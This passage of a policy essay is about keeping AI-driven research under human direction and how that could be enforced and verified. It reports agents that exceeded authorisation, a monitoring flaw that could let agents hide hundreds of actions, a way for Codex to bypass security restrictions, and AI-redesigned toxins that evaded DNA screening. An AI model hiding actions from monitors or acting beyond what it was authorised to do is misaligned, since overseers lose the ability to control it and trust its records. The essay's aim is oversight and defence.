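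AI advice is safest to use when people can check its claims. If a system describes a way to get around its own safeguards, engineers can test the method without having to trust the system. But a system's claim that it is ready to work without approval needs independent evidence. When AI proposes research agendas, Heidari and Mohseni want people to set the standards for judging them and to reject proposals openly enough for others to object. The same conditions could apply when AI proposes a tier for its own work.

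### When the evidence moves faster than the procedure

If nomination took one month, and the evidence review, the assembly's briefing and its deliberations took three months each, the procedure would take ten months before any appeal. At its pace between July and October 2026, Anthropic would finish training seven or eight new models in that time, so the assembly might be discussing systems that the company had already replaced.

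A worldwide process would be slower still. In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore says that, with a few years to do it, the right approach would be to hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible and then a global assembly. She adds that "we may not have that much time".

DemocracyNext's *AI governance* argues that the delay is an advantage, because deliberation might slow things down just enough for people to reach legitimate and safe decisions. But companies could keep developing the technology just as fast while the assembly meets, so an interim rule would have to restrict the riskiest work.

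Another answer is to make some decisions beforehand. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, suggests that an assembly could set limits before an emergency within which officials could act quickly. Assemblies could also review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately.

For vaccine research, the assembly might let the regulator require approval for a new type of experiment as soon as an AI system showed a dangerous skill on a specified test. The restriction would end after 90 days unless the assembly confirmed it. During a pandemic, the regulator might also be allowed to drop routine approvals for design work, but not to let an AI agent start experiments on live virus by itself. This approach works only for dangers that someone has foreseen, so officials would still need some power to stop unexpected ones.

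### What does society owe the people who wait?

If a restriction delays a vaccine, some people will die who would otherwise have lived. Nobody will be able to identify them, so the state can't compensate their families. Nobody can identify the people whom the restriction protects from an accident either, so neither group has a better claim to be counted.

People who expect to gain from the research should have a say in the decision. A randomly selected assembly of 100 might include nobody with a particular rare disease, so patients would need to give evidence or have reserved seats. In 2022, a British citizens' jury of people with experience of genetic conditions voted by a large majority to ask the government to consider allowing embryo editing for serious conditions. Such a group cannot speak for the whole public, but its members can tell an assembly how delaying the research would affect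 patients.

Many of the people affected by a delay may live outside the country that imposes it. An American rule could delay a malaria vaccine, although most people who die of malaria live in Africa and can't vote in American elections or sit in an American assembly. This is one of the better arguments for a global assembly, or at least for letting foreign health ministries appeal.

A state that reserves a field for human direction should also pay for enough reviewers to keep approval waits short, because delays caused by understaffing make nobody safer. Suppose a vaccine would prevent 12,000 deaths a year, or 1,000 a month. Hiring enough reviewers to cut the wait from three months to one would save 2,000 lives without weakening the review.

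Stopping someone else from looking for a cure needs a stronger justification than declining to pay for the search, as governments do when they accept slower progress by not spending more on medicine. Society may therefore owe these people something, even if nobody has a right to the fastest possible research. When they impose a delay, the deciders should at least publish their estimate of the harm it will do. At the next review, a new assembly could compare that estimate with what happened, and loosen the rule if the delay had done more harm than expected and further tests had made the danger seem smaller.

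## How could the line be enforced?

Officials can't watch every researcher, so they have to apply a rule where researchers need something from someone else, such as a grant, publication in a journal, a piece of DNA or access to a data centre. The provider can ask how people and AI systems divided the work, and refuse if the answer isn't good enough.

| Enforcement point | Who can apply it | What they can observe | What they miss | Does it exist today? |
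|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Public funders and charities | Plans, spending and progress reports | Research that companies pay for themselves | Conditions on grants are common; AI-use plans are a proposal |
| Publication | Journals and conferences | The manuscript and the authors' answers | Unpublished work and undisclosed use of AI | Yes, mostly as disclosure rules |
| Laboratories and DNA orders | Safety committees, cloud laboratories and DNA suppliers | Materials, procedures, sequences and customers | Work done only on a computer | Partly; much DNA screening is voluntary |
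| Computing power and model access | Cloud companies and AI developers | The number of chips, the customer and sometimes the requests | Companies' own data centres and downloaded models | Partly |
| Company audits | Regulators and outside auditors | Internal records, systems and staff | Whatever the company withholds or never records | EU powers apply now; Illinois audits start in 2028 |

### Grants and papers

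A funder can enforce its rules by refusing to pay. It could ask every applicant for an AI-use plan, much as NIH has asked for data management plans since 2023. The plan would name the person who chooses the goals, list the decisions an agent may make alone, and say which steps need a person's approval. A team working on a flu vaccine might let its agent design proteins but require the lead scientist to approve every test on live virus. When the team applied for more money, the funder could compare the plan with the laboratory's records.

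Applicants would soon learn what to put in a plan, and some would have an AI system write it, so the funder would need to audit a sample of projects. Plans would also go out of date, because an agent that can only search the literature in the first year of a grant may be able to run the whole project by the fifth. Conditions on public grants also wouldn't cover most research and development in the United States, since businesses pay for about three-quarters of it.

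*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* suggests that funders may achieve more by paying people to explain results and train students than by forbidding them to use AI. If AI does a task better than people, researchers will be tempted to use it in private, and nobody will be able to tell.

Journals can question authors about their work. Many already refuse to list an AI system as an author and ask researchers to disclose how they used one. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that agents can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute. Scientists who use agents would have to manage them carefully, accurately disclose what they did, and answer questions from other scientists and the public.

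The duty to answer questions is the easiest to enforce, because colleagues can ask about a result and expose anyone who falsely claims to understand it. Heidari and Mohseni also want papers to separate core references, which the authors have read and understood, from skimmed references, which they have only consulted. A reviewer could then ask about any core reference and expect a good answer.

But journals review research only after it is finished. If an agent has already made a virus more transmissible, refusing to publish the work may keep the method from spreading but can't undo the experiment. A company can also avoid journal review by not publishing.

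### Materials and DNA

Laboratories and their suppliers can stop an experiment before it starts. Most biologists buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. Before shipping it, a supplier can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Many of the largest suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009 as members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In 2024 the US government issued a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in a May 2025 executive order President Trump told officials to revise or replace it.

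Screening checks whether ordered DNA resembles that of a known threat, but AI can design proteins that do the same thing as a known toxin without closely resembling it. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software missed many toxins that AI tools had redesigned. After an update, the software still missed about 3 percent of the designs most likely to work. The team tested the software without making any of the toxins. A laboratory with its own DNA synthesiser can also avoid screening, unless the machine itself screens what it makes.

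A supplier also can't tell from a sequence whether a person or an agent chose it. To enforce human direction, it would have to ask a named scientist to confirm each order for a dangerous sequence, preferably by a route the agent can't use, such as a phone call. Few orders are dangerous, so this would add little work. A cloud laboratory could do the same for hazardous procedures. Its machines record every step, so an inspector could learn more there than at an ordinary bench. In 2026, AI agents at several companies exceeded what people had authorised, so it matters that someone outside the agent's control applies these checks.

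### Computing power and access to models

Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that it is hard to hide. Illinois, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, though developers might get only 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, reaching the threshold would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A cloud company would certainly notice a customer who rented that many.

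Research agents are much harder to spot than training runs because they need far fewer chips, and a cloud company can't easily distinguish an agent that is designing a new training method from one that is answering customers' emails. The developer of the model often can, because it sees the requests. It could limit risky capabilities to institutions that name a responsible scientist, and close the accounts of those that break the rules. But the most consequential AI research takes place where developers run their own agents on their own chips. No supplier can refuse service in that case, and only someone with access to the company can check how the agents are being used.

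### What current law requires

Neither the current rules in the EU, Illinois and California nor the White House accord reserves any field for human direction. They require or encourage companies to manage risks, disclose information and accept audits. A company could comply with all of them while its AI agents chose every research goal.

The EU has the strongest enforcement powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models, which most research agents run on. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

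But the AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it does little to regulate what agents do inside a laboratory. Its rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include scientific research.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) comes closest to regulating AI research by AI. Most of its duties apply to companies that train frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model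 gets around human oversight. Companies must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring annual independent audits. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company or a fee that depends on the result, and it must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company has written and followed its framework, and the company chooses its own thresholds for what counts as dangerous.

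Illinois can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so the act could enforce a line that a company had drawn for itself. If Anthropic wrote that a named person must approve every training run that an agent proposes, the state could penalise it for letting a run start without approval. However, the company could later remove the promise, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. The fines are also small. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would risk up to $1.5 billion in the EU, but at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois and $3 million for each later one.

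California's two new laws mostly regulate the auditors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. By 2028, a state agency must set out how auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks can qualify as "independent verification organizations". *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the state senator who wrote the bill, calls this a first-in-the-nation framework. The law explicitly doesn't require companies to hire one of these organisations. If someone sued over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the identified standards would count as relevant evidence but wouldn't settle the case.

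California's other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), unregistered auditors may not sell the audits it covers from January 2029, and registered ones may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. This should make it harder for a company to hire a friendly auditor, but the register may open a year after the Illinois audits begin.

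The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is supposed to have a team that tests its controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them, and an independent board committee that makes sure managers fix any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits and both claim to have complied with the accord.

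### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to accept embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but for an outside organisation. An auditor who visits once a year depends heavily on the company's written records. An embedded evaluator could attend the meeting where managers decide whether to let an agent start a training run, and see whether anyone seriously considers refusing.

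The first published reviews of this kind began before the pledges. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes one at OpenAI that lasted from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher. The researchers could use OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. However, someone accompanied them on site, and they had to work on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

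Evaluators found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The evaluators also found a way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

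OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more transparency in future. Companies, meanwhile, worry that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, examined the speed of the company's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic let METR interview employees and review internal data. In a post carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This suggests that people still do much of the essential work, but it doesn't show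 how often they reject an agent's proposal. McCandlish also said the assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic has pledged to accept.

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. That makes it more independent than a paid auditor, but it still depends on companies inviting it back. To enforce a law, embedded evaluators would need a legal right to stay after an unwelcome finding and to tell a regulator what the company had redacted. Regulators could also assign the evaluators, so that companies couldn't choose the ones they liked.

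### What would prove that people directed a project?

To prove to an evaluator that people directed a project in which agents did most of the work, a company might produce a log of approvals, the name of the person responsible, figures on how many proposals reviewers refused, and a scientist who can explain the project. All of this evidence is useful, but a company could fake any of it.

A log records who approved what, and when, but not whether the person thought about the decision. Software can make entries very hard to change afterwards, but someone could still approve a hundred plans in a morning or give an agent their password, and an AI system could write a plausible reason for every approval. An evaluator might notice approvals a few seconds apart, though a company that expected the check could easily space them out. The log may also be incomplete, as it would have been if agents had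 used the weakness at OpenAI to hide their actions.

Making a named person responsible for an AI system gives that person a reason to pay attention to it. An article in the National Law Review proposes borrowing this idea from financial regulation, which requires brokers to name the people who supervise their automated systems. A firm would assign a senior person to answer for each highly autonomous AI system. That person would have the authority to pause the system and would understand it well enough to know when to do so. The firm would also need documented human approval before a model could modify itself or build its successor.

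A company could fake this by appointing someone with an impressive title but no power, who will take the blame if something goes wrong. An evaluator should ask whether the person has ever paused a system, whether they needed permission, and what happened to their career afterwards. If nothing has gone wrong yet, there may be no pause to examine. The evaluator could then arrange a drill in which the person has to stop a running project without warning.

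Refusal rates are the easiest evidence to manipulate. If reviewers approved all 1,000 of an agent's proposals, the company could have the agent submit 53 absurd ones as well, and rejecting those would raise the refusal rate to 5 percent. Even without manipulation, a low refusal rate is ambiguous, because reviewers may approve almost everything when the proposals are good. Planting flawed proposals is more informative, as long as an outsider writes them and nobody warns the reviewers.

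A scientist who has to defend a decision in an oral examination without AI's help could cheat by having an AI system coach them the night before. Examiners can make this harder by giving short notice and asking about the options the scientist rejected. But even an excellent answer proves only that the scientist understands the project, whose goal an AI agent may have chosen.

An experiment could come closer to showing whether people or an AI agent made the choice. Suppose the agent regularly ranks ten acceptable research goals and people pick one. In a random sample of cases, an evaluator could secretly shuffle the list before anyone saw it. People who judged the goals on their merits would pick the goal listed first about one time in ten. If they picked it eight times in ten, they would mostly be accepting what they believed was the agent's ranking. The test needs many decisions to be reliable,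 so it would suit a funder that awards hundreds of grants better than a laboratory that chooses one goal a year.

A company would find it much harder to fake all of this evidence at once, because the log, the interviews and the test results would have to agree. Many employees would also know about the deception. The Illinois act forbids developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who tell the state about a violation or a specific danger of catastrophe. A law that reserved a field for human direction could extend that protection to anyone who reported a fake approval.

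### Moving research abroad

A strict rule may lead researchers to work in another country. In 2016 John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, announced the birth of a baby with DNA from three people. US rules effectively barred the procedure, so his team had carried it out in Mexico. An AI research project can be even easier to move, since a company can rent computers in another country without sending staff there.

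Countries can reduce the incentive to move research abroad by controlling what companies may sell. The AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market even if their developers are in California. Drug regulators already examine how researchers ran foreign trials before accepting the results, and they could also ask who directed the work. A company that wanted to sell a vaccine in Europe would then need to keep evidence that humans had directed the research, wherever it took place.

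That won't help when the danger comes from the research itself. A virus that escapes from a foreign laboratory can spread into the country regardless of its rules. A company could also move its AI research abroad and use the resulting model only internally, so regulators would have no product to refuse.

### Models that anyone can download

Rules about model access work only while the developer controls the model. Once a company releases an open model, people can download it, remove its safeguards and run it on their own computers. The developer can't see what they ask it or shut it off. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

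If that gap held, a capability that developers restricted in January might be freely available by May. The estimate is for general capability, so an open model might take much longer to match a closed one at something specialised, such as designing viruses. Even so, access rules are better at delaying the spread of a capability than at preventing it permanently. Governments could use the delay to improve DNA screening or find weaknesses that a new model could exploit.

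Open models weaken the other checks less. Someone who designs a dangerous virus with a downloaded model still needs DNA, equipment and a place to work, and a scientist who uses such a model for a publicly funded project still has to answer to the funder. But in purely computational fields, there may be no later point when anyone could intervene. A small group that used an open model to improve AI training methods would need only computers, and might rent too few to attract attention.

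### What countries would have to verify

Without verification, an international agreement to keep a field under human direction would depend on trust. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it.

Countries would first have to agree on what to count. They could declare their large data centres and high-security laboratories, and let inspectors check the declarations against satellite images, electricity use and records of chip sales. The Chemical Weapons Convention already sends inspectors into declared chemical plants, with rules to protect trade secrets. For AI, inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Researchers have proposed hardware that could confirm the size of a training run without revealing the model, but it would have to withstand tampering by a government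 with physical access to it.

These methods could verify a limit on large training runs fairly well, because such runs need tens of thousands of chips. But they couldn't show who had chosen the goals of the research, because a data centre could use the same amount of electricity whether people or agents directed the work.

To verify human direction, countries would have to let foreign or international evaluators examine approvals and question scientists in some of their most secret laboratories. They would also need a procedure for unannounced visits, protection for people who report cheating, and an agreed penalty for it. The United States and China are unlikely to accept all of this soon. They could start with a narrower promise that is easier to check. For example, each could require two named people to authorise any training run above an agreed size, and let inspectors interview them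 afterwards.
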